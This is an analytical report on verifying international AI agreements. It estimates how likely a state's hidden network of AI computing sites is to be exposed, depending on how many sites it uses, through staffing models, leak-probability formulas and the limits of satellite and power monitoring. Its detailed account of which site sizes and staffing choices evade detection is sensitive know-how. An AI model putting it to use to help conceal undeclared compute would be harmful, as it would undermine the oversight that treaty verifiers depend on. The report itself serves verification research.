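# How likely a hidden network of many small AI computing sites is to be exposed

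## What a hidden network of computing sites is and what counts as exposure

A hidden network of computing sites is a set of covert sites, places where a state keeps undeclared artificial-intelligence (AI) chips that an international agreement requires it to declare. No such agreement is in force yet, but researchers have drafted several, and much of their work concerns how the parties would check on one another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) lists detecting undeclared "dark compute" as a critical challenge for such agreements.

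A state that wanted to cheat could put its hidden chips in one large building or spread them over many small ones. Small sites are harder to pick out from the air, but having many of them requires more guards, technicians, suppliers and deliveries, so more people might talk and more records might surface. Whether spreading the chips raises or lowers the programme's overall risk of exposure depends on which effect is larger.

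### The limit, the register and the search

Developers make AI systems more capable largely by using more computation to train them. Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before its training is complete, so people drafting agreements on AI limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which can be counted. These are known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The paper presents these numbers as best guesses.

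An outsider cannot count operations directly, but chips are easier to track because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025), giving its location and the type and number of its chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. The draft ties the 16 H100-equivalent threshold to the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach.

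A register covers only what states choose to enter in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a separate goal of verifying that nobody holds hidden data centres or large, decentralised collections of chips. Three of its six verification layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence activities. It classes satellite images as a supplement. A whistleblower here means an insider who reports a violation on their own initiative, while human intelligence is information that a foreign service obtains from people, including defectors and agents it has recruited. A report from either source can lead to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site. Inspections are especially important because much of the verification technology does not exist yet, and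 physical access can often substitute for it (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

Until recently, a state had little reason to spread its chips across many sites, because chips working on one training run had to exchange data constantly over very fast links. Newer methods let groups of chips work alone for a while and then share compressed updates. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs and concluded that sites with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections could train large models, although links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as in a single cluster, and the efficiency losses grow with the number of sites. The experiments behind his main efficiency factors used at most 16 copies of a model training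 in parallel, and he extrapolates from them to as many as 250 times that number. There is good evidence that a state could train one model across a handful of sites, but the claim that it could do so across a thousand is a projection.

### Two claims about dispersal

Rahman thinks that dispersing an operation gives a verifier more chances to detect it. Hundreds of sites need procurement, installation and maintenance, and any of the workers involved might report the operation. He writes that a distributed operation therefore has "an attack surface proportional to its node count", where a node is a site and "attack surface" is a computer security term for all the points where an outsider could get in. A centralised project, by contrast, could in principle run with a small team inside one secure building.

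*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes, however, that smaller facilities leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. It concludes that as sites shrink, finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail, before tracking new chips or policing declared ones.

The two claims are compatible as they stand, because Rahman counts across the network and Koopmanschap and Barten look at a single site. Exposure depends on the footprint, meaning all the people, suppliers, contracts and deliveries that a hidden programme needs. If a site with a tenth of the chips needs a tenth of the people, splitting one site into ten leaves the total staff unchanged, and Rahman's claim of proportional growth fails. But if every site needs some minimum crew however few chips it holds, the total rises with each added site. It rises in full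 proportion to the number of sites only if each small site needs as many people as the original large one. Neither paper gives staff figures, so neither shows where the real case falls between no growth and fully proportional growth.

An informed person is someone who knows enough about the programme for a report from them to be useful. An electrician who services the cooling of an ordinary-looking building belongs to the footprint but may have nothing useful to report. A state can limit the number of informed people through compartmentation, which means restricting each person's knowledge to what their own task requires. The leak rate is the chance that one informed person gives the programme away in one year. Rahman's claim about proportionality therefore holds only if some of the extra staff at each extra site are informed and their leak rate is high enough to matter. Rahman rates whistleblower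 programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because a foreign whistleblower programme cannot easily reach a state's insiders. Scher and colleagues rate the same programmes "very useful" for international verification at every site size they consider. Both ratings are judgements made without data on how often insiders talk.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

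"The secret got out" can describe at least four different things.

Exposure may mean only that someone who knows about the network has told an outsider, such as a relative, a journalist or a foreign diplomat. Many such remarks lead to nothing further.

Exposure may mean that someone who can act received the report and believed it. The verifying side then has a lead, which is an unconfirmed first report or trace that points to a possible covert site. Belief is a hurdle, since a challenge inspection in the draft by Scher and colleagues requires credible information and then a consensus of the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China. If the accused state sits on that council, it can block the visit. Intelligence services could still pursue the lead by their own means, and Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to run independent verification efforts.

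Exposure of a site comes next, and it means that another state or an inspectorate has confirmed that one covert site exists. Inspectors who get inside can easily confirm this, since server racks and their cooling are unmistakable. Under the draft, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call, and observers may watch the site and check departing vehicles in the meantime.

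The programme is exposed when there is enough confirmed evidence to show that a state is running an organised violation. Finding one large site would show this almost at once, because few governments could pass off a huge undeclared data centre as an oversight. But if inspectors find a hundred chips in a rented unit, the government can blame a careless company. Rahman writes that inspecting a single node can yield evidence that exposes the broader operation, but also that a regulator who finds a node may be unable to prove that it is part of a larger operation. Because some training methods tolerate the loss of individual sites, he advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across a suspected network.

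The chance of exposure through talk is therefore at most the chance that someone talks. Spreading the computing across many sites may well raise the chance that someone talks, but it may also make it harder to get from one confirmed site to a confirmed programme than it would be with a single large building. An estimate that covers only the first leak leaves out this second effect.

### One hundred thousand chips, divided four ways

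The comparison uses the example of a state that hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 100 megawatts (MW), in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 equal sites. The power figure is rounded but realistic. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the data centre directory of the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a working site in Nebraska at about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW, or roughly 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

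This is a serious violation however the state divides the chips. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. Even a single one of the thousand small sites, with 100 H100-equivalents, would pass it in about 117 days. Each small site is also well above the size at which registration becomes compulsory.

The table shows what each site would look like from outside and lists Scher and colleagues' ratings of two methods of international verification.

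| Sites | H100-equivalents per site | Power per site | Outward signs | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, electrical substation | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Somewhat useful | No rating |
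| 1,000 | 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits a 12-metre container | No rating | No rating |

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the drop to cooling equipment, which reveals a data centre in satellite images but becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has to shed 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small looks odd. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents has no towers, and its chillers are of a kind also found on supermarkets and mid-sized offices. A site of 100 can use packaged air-conditioning of a kind found on 43% of commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but only of the same exteriors, and the suspected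 state can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws a high, flat load day and night. An analyst looking for a 10 MW site would have to distinguish it from somewhere between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide, as well as from cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A 100 kW site resembles any mid-sized business with refrigeration or round-the-clock equipment, and the United States alone has millions of those. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power does not appear in the utility's records.

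The 10 MW boundary, where the ten-site version of the example sits exactly, is uncertain. It comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier on known data centres in 2025. The classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed every site below it, but there were only four of these smaller sites, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. The boundary also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The contrast between the one-site and thousand-site cases probably holds despite both caveats, but the size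 below which detection fails could be well above or below 10 MW.

Other technical methods do little to fill the gap. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to a building, so they can help check a suspected site but are nearly useless for searching a country. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays within each site's internal network, and a site's outside traffic can look like that of an ordinary business. Mapping from public sources tends to find large, conspicuous sites. Epoch AI's catalogue covers facilities with about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

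Inspectors cannot visit every site. The draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state's territory, so inspecting a thousand covert sites there would take fifty years, even with a complete list of addresses. Inspectors therefore need information about where to go. Purchase records can help, although they more often identify a chip's owner than its location. For the smallest sites, the address will most likely have to come from someone who worked at or supplied the site, or from delivery paperwork.

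## Counting the sites, staff and contractors

The number of people who run a hidden network depends on the size of its headquarters, the number of its sites and the number of chips it holds. A short formula adds these up:

N = F + a·k + b·C

Here N is the total staff, F is the central staff who work for the programme as a whole, k is the number of sites, and a is the staff each site needs however few chips it holds. C is the number of chips in H100-equivalents, and b is the staff each extra chip requires. The number of people added by dispersal depends on a, because the other two terms stay the same when the state divides its chips among more sites.

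Commercial operators divide their work in much the same way. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021) sorts more than 230 data centre job roles for a forecast by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators. It treats strategy and business support as roles that an organisation fills once for all its sites, so these belong to F. Every data centre larger than a server room needs an electrician and a hardware technician, so those belong to a. Small sites therefore employ more people per unit of computing than large ones.

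A programme of 100,000 H100-equivalents would plausibly have from a handful to a few hundred sites, with 1,000 as an upper limit.

### Staff that every site needs

A guard post filled round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A hundred such posts take 420 people, before allowing for leave. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, allows for leave by dividing the hours of work in a year by the hours one person is available. At 1,800 available hours a year, a typical full-time figure, one post takes 4.9 people and a hundred take about 490. *Critical Facility Operations*, an article in the trade magazine Mission Critical, gives a similar figure, with a minimum of 10 operators to keep two people present at all times, or five per position.

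It is less clear whether a covert site needs anyone there at night. Van Loo recommends one or two qualified operators round the clock, but only for facilities whose owners cannot tolerate interruptions. If the owners can tolerate them, FacilitiesNet's *Operations Objectives Should Drive Data Center Staffing Decisions* accepts a single weekday shift, which Mission Critical puts at five to seven people. Van Loo also describes a working data centre where technicians came in two or three days a week and security guards watched the alarms in between.

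The smallest sites may have no permanent staff. Ascierto and colleagues assumed that data centres of up to 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres) rely mainly on remote support and have no round-the-clock staff on site. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres, so at the same density a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 200 square metres. The sites in the 100-site and 1,000-site versions of the example are therefore smaller than 465 square metres, while those in the ten-site version are well above that size.

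| Staffing pattern | People per site (a) | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 0.1 | A team of two spends one working day a month at each site |
| One guard post, round the clock | 4.2 to 5 | 168 hours a week, before and after leave |
| Weekday shift of operators | 5 to 7 | Mission Critical's figure |
| Two operators and one guard, round the clock | About 15 | Three positions at five people each |

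The range for a is thus 0.1 to 15. Commercial practice for small sites suggests a value at the bottom of that range. But a site with 100 H100-equivalents holds about $3 million of chips at 2025 prices, and if the state leaves it unattended, a burglary or fire could bring in the local police or fire brigade. A middle value of 5, equal to one guard post and nothing else, is reasonable for a state unwilling to take that risk.

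### Staff that grows with the chips

Published staffing figures by size are rare, and the most useful one comes from Virginia, which has a heavy concentration of data centres. Company representatives told the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) that a typical building of 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them on contract. This is a rounded figure from the industry, not a payroll count.

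To convert JLARC's staffing figure into staff per chip, an analyst needs to know how much power such a building draws, which the figure does not include. *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary by the Virginia Association of Counties, puts the state's roughly 340 data centres at 5 GW in total, which gives an estimate of about 15 MW each. But JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* describes 5 to 20 MW as small and says a typical new centre now draws more than 100 MW.

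Suppose that 10 of the 50 workers are the minimum crew for any site of this kind, and that the other 40 are there because of the amount of equipment. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a 15 MW building corresponds to 15,000 chips and a 100 MW building to 100,000. The 40 workers then come to 2.7 per thousand chips in the smaller building and 0.4 in the larger. A fair range for b is 0.4 to 3 people per thousand H100-equivalents, with 1 as a middle value. For the whole example, that means 40 to 300 people, however the state divides the chips among sites.

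Most of Virginia's data centres do ordinary computing. AI hardware uses more power per rack, so an AI site should need fewer racks and fewer people per megawatt, though its more complex cooling could require more staff. Official employment figures don't settle the question, because they can include many people who never visit a site. The Virginia Public Access Project's *Data Center Employment*, for example, counts everyone who works in data processing, hosting and related services. George Mason University (2022) put data centre employment in Virginia at over 13,000, or about 38 people for each of the 340 centres. That appears to support JLARC's figure, but the count may also include people who work elsewhere.

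### Central staff and the total

The central staff includes the people who plan the training run, buy equipment, pay bills and handle security. None of the industry figures covers such a team in a secret programme, so the range used here, 50 to 500 with a middle value of 150, is a judgement. An error in F, the number of central staff, would greatly affect the estimate of absolute risk, because these people know the most. It would have less effect on the comparison between one site and many, because F is roughly the same in each case.

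The table applies the formula to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The low estimate uses the smallest value of each quantity (F = 50, a = 0.1, b = 0.4 per thousand), the middle estimate uses 150, 5 and 1, and the high estimate uses 500, 15 and 3.

| Sites | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 255 | 815 |
| 10 | 91 | 300 | 950 |
| 100 | 100 | 750 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 5,250 | 15,800 |

The middle and high estimates support Rahman's view that dispersal takes a much larger team, but no column shows staff growing in full proportion to the number of sites. Going from one site to a thousand multiplies the staff by about 2 in the low estimate and by about 20 in the other two. Mixing the low and high figures widens the range, from a factor of 1.1 with many central staff and unattended sites to about 144 with few central staff and a large crew at every site.

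In the middle estimate, site crews outnumber everyone else only when there are more than 50 sites. Below that, the central staff and the people who look after the chips make up most of the total, so it matters little if an analyst can't tell whether a state has five sites or fifteen. Above 50 sites, *a* becomes the most important number to get right, because site crews make up most of the total.

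### Repairs

Chips fail at any site, and someone has to deal with the failures. The usual benchmark for the failure rate is Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which Rahman cites and which is old by the standards of the field. It recorded 419 unexpected interruptions to a training run on 16,384 H100 chips over 54 days. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and the rest had other causes, such as software bugs. The run used 21.2 million chip-hours, so there was about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a hundred thousand chips running for a year, or 876 million chip-hours, would have about 17,000 interruptions. This is an upper estimate of the repair work because it counts every interruption as a failure.

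Dividing the chips among more sites doesn't change the total number of failures, only where they happen. A single large site would have about 47 a day. With 100 sites, each would have about one every two days, and with 1,000 sites, each would have about one every three weeks.

The repairs need little labour. If every failure took two hours of hands-on work, 17,000 failures would occupy about 19 full-time technicians. The true number is probably smaller, because some failures are in software, a remote restart clears others, and an operator can leave failed parts in place for a while. Ascierto and colleagues list this practice, called "fail in place", among the ways large operators save on maintenance. In the 1,000-site case, a team that visited each site once a month would find one or two failed parts, which two people could easily deal with in a day. Chip repairs alone therefore do not require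 a state to put a technician at every site.

Monthly visits to 1,000 sites add up to 12,000 trips a year, and somebody might notice the visitor on any of them. Rahman lists being able to maintain all the hardware in one place as one reason developers prefer large clusters.

Power and cooling equipment also differs from chips because each site needs its own. A thousand sites have at least a thousand electrical installations and a thousand cooling systems to service, many more than one large building would have. Power is also the most common source of trouble at commercial data centres. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that 47% of operators had suffered an outage with real consequences in the past three years, and that 56% of those who named a cause for the latest one blamed power, though the second figure is based on only 85 answers. Electrical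 faults usually require a licensed electrician, who may well come from outside the programme.

The failure rate comes from one training run on one generation of chips, and later hardware may be more or less reliable. But even a rate three times as high would add only about 40 technicians across the whole programme, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of guards.

### Contractors, builders and neighbours

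The formula counts full-time-equivalent positions, so it understates how many people could leak. Ascierto and colleagues count two half-time jobs at two data centres as one position, and many specialists work at a site for only a few hours a year. An electrician who spends two days a year at a site adds almost nothing to N but could still reveal the site.

Staff turnover also increases the number of people who know about a site. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025) reports the highest turnover among junior facilities staff, and Donnellan and colleagues found that competitors had hired staff away from 28% of operators. Neither finding gives the share of workers who leave each year. If a fifth left each year, an average of 1.6 people would hold each job over three years, and the 420 guards at a hundred posts would become about 670 people who remember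 something about where they worked. A state can forbid its employees to resign, but it has less control over an outside firm's staff. Uptime Institute's *Operators struggle to retain staff and fill vacant positions* (2024) found that contractors and temporary agencies were adding staff faster than owner-operators.

Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. Construction can employ up to 1,500 workers at a site, according to JLARC, and one building takes 12 to 18 months, according to George Mason University (2026). In the middle estimate, a single covert site of 100 MW might involve six times as many builders as permanent staff. Small sites can go into existing buildings and need only electricians, cooling engineers and a few fitters. With crews of ten, fitting out 1,000 sites would involve 10,000 people if no crew worked twice, or 500 if each crew fitted out 20 sites.

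Counting builders narrows the gap in headcount between the two designs. In the middle estimate, one large site involves about 1,750 people including its builders, while a thousand small ones involve between 5,750 and 15,250, depending on how often the crews are reused. That is three to nine times as many people, compared with twenty times as many when only permanent staff are counted. Rahman's description of a centralised project run by a small team in one secure building is reasonable for the years of operation but leaves out construction.

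Other outsiders come into contact with a site without ever working for the programme.

| Outsiders | What brings them | What they can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians and cooling engineers | Installation, servicing, faults | Power and cooling out of proportion to the building, and often the racks |
| Network providers | Connecting and repairing lines | The address, the customer and the capacity ordered |
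| Carriers | Deliveries and removals | Heavy or frequent loads, and who signs for them |
| Landlords | The lease, alterations, visits | The tenant, the building work and the electricity bill |
| Neighbours | Living or working nearby | Noise, generator tests, guards and vehicles at odd hours |

Neighbours could also expose a site, but they are easy to overlook because they don't work there. JLARC recommended that Virginia let local governments set limits on low-frequency sound from data centres, which suggests that residents notice the larger ones. JLARC also found that all data centres have backup generators. Operators have to test these, which makes noise. A small site is quieter but more likely to have neighbours close by.

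If 1,000 sites each used five outsiders, and no outsider served more than one site, that would add 5,000 people, about as many as the entire staff in the middle estimate. Suppliers and carriers also leave paperwork, which is a separate source of leads that doesn't depend on anyone talking.

### How far automation lowers the numbers

Automation could reduce both a and b, as remote monitoring already has. Uptime Institute says better monitoring and more resilient equipment have reduced the perceived need for people on site, particularly outside working hours.

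Letting software run a site is a larger step, and most operators are not ready to take it. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators in spring 2026 which decisions they would leave to a properly trained AI system. Of those asked, 71% would let it analyse sensor data and rank alarms, and 65% would let it plan maintenance. Only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment, up from 14%. The share who would allow no AI at all rose by three percentage points.

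The respondents were commercial operators, who could lose customers over outages. A state running a covert site might accept more outages in return for fewer witnesses, so the survey probably understates what such a state would do. The questions also concerned software that reads data and changes settings, which can take over monitoring from staff but cannot swap out a failed power supply. A robot that swapped parts reliably could reduce repair visits, though someone would have to install and repair the robot.

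Running a site without staff makes it less reliable. Van Loo attributes 42% of the incidents that data centres avoided to good maintenance and to on-site technicians who caught problems early. He warns that a single fault in an unattended building often leads to others that only a person can correct. Each serious fault then brings in people at short notice, who may be whichever contractors are available. Automation would therefore replace some of a site's staff with outsiders who visit occasionally.

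Small sites have little left to automate, since commercial operators already run them without permanent staff. The low value of 0.1 covers only visits for physical work. Better software would mainly bring larger sites, such as those with 10,000 H100-equivalents, closer to that value. This would change the total little, because ten sites with crews of 15 employ only 150 people. Evidence on whether a state guards its smallest sites would change the estimate most, since in the 1,000-site case the difference between a guard post and monthly visits at each site is 4,900 people.

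### People present and informed persons

Most of the people counted so far are not informed persons. A guard at a rented building, for example, may know only that it contains computers.

Even people who work next to the equipment may not know what it does. In colocation data centres, where a company rents space to others, the tenants bring their own hardware and staff. JLARC reports that one building often houses 20 or more tenants. Donnellan and colleagues note that the companies running such buildings cannot see how heavily the tenants' servers are working, let alone on what. Powerful racks are no longer unusual either, so a cooling engineer may not find a hot, dense one suspicious. In the 2026 survey, 24% of operators had at least one rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more, and ordinary business software was the most common reason for the densest racks, ahead of AI training.

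An agreement would make hidden sites easier for workers to recognise. In the control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, every AI chip sits in a monitored facility with tamper-proof cameras, and inspectors initially have continuing access. A technician who knows what a declared site looks like could then tell that something is wrong when handling AI chips in a building with no cameras or inspectors. Verifiers can increase the number of informed people simply by publicising what declared sites look like.

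The state could employ fewer people by having each team look after several sites, but this would weaken compartmentation because each person would know more locations. With monthly visits, 100 people in teams of two could look after 1,000 sites, at 20 sites per team. Each person would see the same kind of equipment in 20 places and could report 20 addresses, while a guard who works at a single site could give away only one.

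The next table gives rough numbers for this. It assumes that all the central staff are informed, along with half of the people who look after the chips and half of the crew at a single large site. It also assumes that 2% to 20% of the crew at the guarded small sites are informed, as are between half and all of the travelling technicians. These shares are judgements rather than measurements. The table leaves out builders and other outsiders.

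| Arrangement | Staff | Informed persons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, low estimate | 90 | About 70 |
| 1,000 sites with visits only, low estimate | 190 | 120 to 170 |
| 1 site, middle estimate | 255 | About 200 |
| 1,000 guarded sites, middle estimate | 5,250 | 300 to 1,200 |

On these assumptions, dividing the programme into a thousand sites multiplies the number of informed persons by between 1.5 and 6, even where it multiplies the staff by 20. Removing the guards cuts the staff from 5,250 to 190, though part of that drop comes from the low estimate's smaller central team. The number of informed persons falls much less, by a factor of about two if few guards were informed and up to ten if many were. Using the full headcount in a probability calculation would therefore overstate the effect of dispersal, in some cases severely.

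## Calculating the chance of exposure from the number of sites

Suppose every informed person has the same small chance p of giving the programme away in a year, and whether one of them talks has no effect on whether another does. One person then stays silent for a year with chance 1 − p. Two people both stay silent with chance (1 − p)², and N people all stay silent for T years with chance (1 − p)^(N·T). When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance that nobody gives the programme away is therefore e^(−p·N·T), and the chance that at least one person does is the remainder:

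P = 1 − exp(−p·N·T)

N·T is measured in person-years, so fifty people who know about the programme for one year pose the same risk as ten who know for five. Multiplying N·T by p gives the expected number of leaks. P is nearly equal to that number when it is small, but levels off just below 100% when it is large, because a single leak is enough to expose the programme.

### A worked example

The staffing formula N = F + a·k + b·C gives N. The example assumes 200 central staff (F), 15 people per site (a), 0.01 people per chip (b) and 100,000 H100-equivalents (C). It also assumes a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 and a programme that runs for two years. Two years is a reasonable length because Rahman puts the practical limit for an illicit training run under a strict agreement at 740 days, after which a rival who started later with better hardware and software would overtake it.

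| Sites | Informed persons | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,215 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,350 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 100 | 2,700 | 0.54 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 16,200 | 3.24 | 96% |

These values illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. Fifteen people per site is the top of the range supported by the staffing evidence, and 0.01 people per chip is more than three times the top of its range. The example also assumes that every employee is informed, which certainly overstates the number who would be. With a more realistic 0.001 people per chip, the chance of exposure drops to 6% for the single site and stays at 95% for the thousand sites, so the high figure for staff per chip makes dispersal look less important than it may be.

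Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, derived a similar formula to test whether hoaxes such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He calculates the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and uses it as the yearly rate of leaks. Because a chance can't exceed 1, his formula never allows for more than one expected leak a year, however many people know. It gives an 80% chance of exposure for the thousand sites instead of 96%, and would give no more than 86% over two years even if a million people knew. For the single site, the results are close, at 20% with his formula and 22% with the uncapped one. The uncapped formula is better here because it follows directly from the assumption that people act independently.

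### When extra sites begin to matter

Ten sites barely differ from one because the nine extra crews add only 135 people to an organisation of 1,215. The central staff and the people who look after the chips number 1,200 in both cases. Site crews outnumber them only when a·k is greater than F + b·C, which happens above

k = (F + b·C) / a

or 80 sites in the example. With the middle staffing values from the previous section, the same formula gives 50.

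An analyst can also start with a chance of exposure and calculate the number of sites. A 50% chance requires 0.69 expected leaks, which means 3,466 informed people and about 151 sites. A 90% chance requires 2.3 expected leaks and about 688 sites. The estimated chance of exposure stays between 22% and 26% for one to twenty sites, but mistaking 100 sites for 400 raises it from 42% to 76%.

### Staff that changes over time

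Few programmes have the same number of people from start to finish. If N changes, the analyst adds up the person-years over the whole period, which is what an integral does:

P = 1 − exp(−∫ p·N(t) dt), from time 0 to T

Suppose the state opens its thousand sites at a steady pace over the two years. The number of informed persons rises from 1,200 to 16,200, with an average of 8,700. Over two years that is 17,400 person-years, which gives 1.74 expected leaks and an 82% chance of exposure. If every site had been open from the first day, the chance would be 96%.

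Grimes's original paper got this case wrong. It multiplied the current rate of leaks by all the time that had passed, so when the number of conspirators shrank, the calculated chance that the secret was already out shrank too. In one example, with 5,000 people and half of them disappearing every ten years, the chance of exposure peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the product with the integral of that rate over time, so the curves no longer fall. In the same example, the chance now levels off at about 30%.

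Grimes assumed that people who disappear can no longer talk, but former staff still can, so N(t) has to include them. If a fifth of the staff left each year and the state replaced them, the average number of informed people over two years would be 20% higher. The chance of exposure would rise from 22% to 25% for one site and from 96% to 98% for a thousand sites.

A secret can come out much sooner when the number of people who know it grows. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calculated how long public health bodies with about 53,000 employees could have hidden a hoax. He found an even chance of exposure within 171 weeks if only those employees knew, and within 50 weeks if the growing number of researchers publishing on the virus also knew.

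Rahman describes a choice between running a smaller operation for longer, which gives an investigator more time, and running a larger one for a shorter period, which requires more sites. The choice makes almost no difference to the expected number of leaks by staff. A thousand sites running for two years produce 3.24 expected leaks, while two thousand sites doing the same computing in one year, with twice as many chips in total, produce 3.22. However, the shorter run leaves more former staff who know about it.

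### An uncertain leak rate

Nobody knows p to within even a factor of ten. Grimes's estimates from three exposed scandals differ by a factor of 60. Putting the average of the plausible values into the formula overestimates the chance of exposure for a large network.

Averaging over possible leak rates lowers the estimated chance of exposure because the curve levels off, so a lower rate reduces the chance far more than a higher rate raises it. With a thousand sites and a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of exposure is 96%. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance rises only to 99.8%, but if it is a tenth as high, the chance falls to 28%.

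A gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for quantities that cannot be negative, makes this precise. It has a mean m and a shape s, and a smaller shape means more uncertainty. Averaging the formula over all values of p gives

P = 1 − (1 + m·N·T/s)^(−s)

With a shape of 0.5 and the same mean of 1 in 10,000, the true rate has a one-in-four chance of being below a tenth of the mean and about a one-in-twelve chance of being above three times the mean. This distribution is wide, but not excessively so given the spread in Grimes's estimates.

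| Sites | Leak rate known | Leak rate uncertain, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 18% |
| 10 | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 42% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 63% |

The thousand-site network's chance of exposure falls from near certainty to roughly two in three. Adding sites can't remove this uncertainty, because if people in that state hardly ever talk, a leak is unlikely even among thousands of them.

### Sites that share a culture, a security service or a supplier

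The uncertain-rate calculation assumes that everyone in the programme has the same unknown leak rate, which is also a form of dependence. Staff may all face the same police, share the same view of the agreement and fear the same punishment, so if one site stays silent, the others are more likely to be silent too. If each person's rate were drawn independently from the same gamma distribution, high and low rates would average out across 16,200 people and the answer would return to 96%.

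Real programmes probably lie between these extremes. Suppose ten organisations run 100 sites each, with a tenth of the other staff, and each organisation has its own unknown rate. The chance of exposure is then 92%. It therefore depends more on the number of groups that differ in loyalty and discipline than on the number of sites. A state with a thousand sites under one security service should worry less than the simple formula implies, but it should worry more if several ministries and private firms run the network together.

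A common supplier creates a different problem for the state. If one firm provides cooling equipment to every site, a leak at that firm can expose the programme however many sites there are. With q as the chance of such a leak over the whole period, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − q)·exp(−p·N·T)

If q is 20%, a network of one site has a 37% chance of exposure, rising to 39% with ten sites, 53% with a hundred and 97% with a thousand. The shared supplier keeps the risk from falling below q, however few sites there are, and makes the number of sites matter less. An analyst who knows of such a supplier should account for its risk separately and leave its staff out of N, to avoid counting them twice.

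### Smaller sites are harder to see

So far the calculation has covered only people. Satellites, aircraft and electricity records are a separate way to expose the network, and they work best against large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. To calculate the combined chance, the analyst multiplies together each method's chance of finding nothing and subtracts the product from 1.

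The next table calculates the chance of exposure using assumed chances of finding a site from outside within two years. These start at 80% for one enormous site and fall steeply for smaller ones, because sites below 10 MW lack visible cooling equipment. They also allow for some concealment, without which an open search might well find every 10 MW site.

| Sites | Chance of seeing a given site | Outside methods find at least one | Staff leak | Either |
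|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 22% | 84% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 24% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 42% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 96% | 96% |

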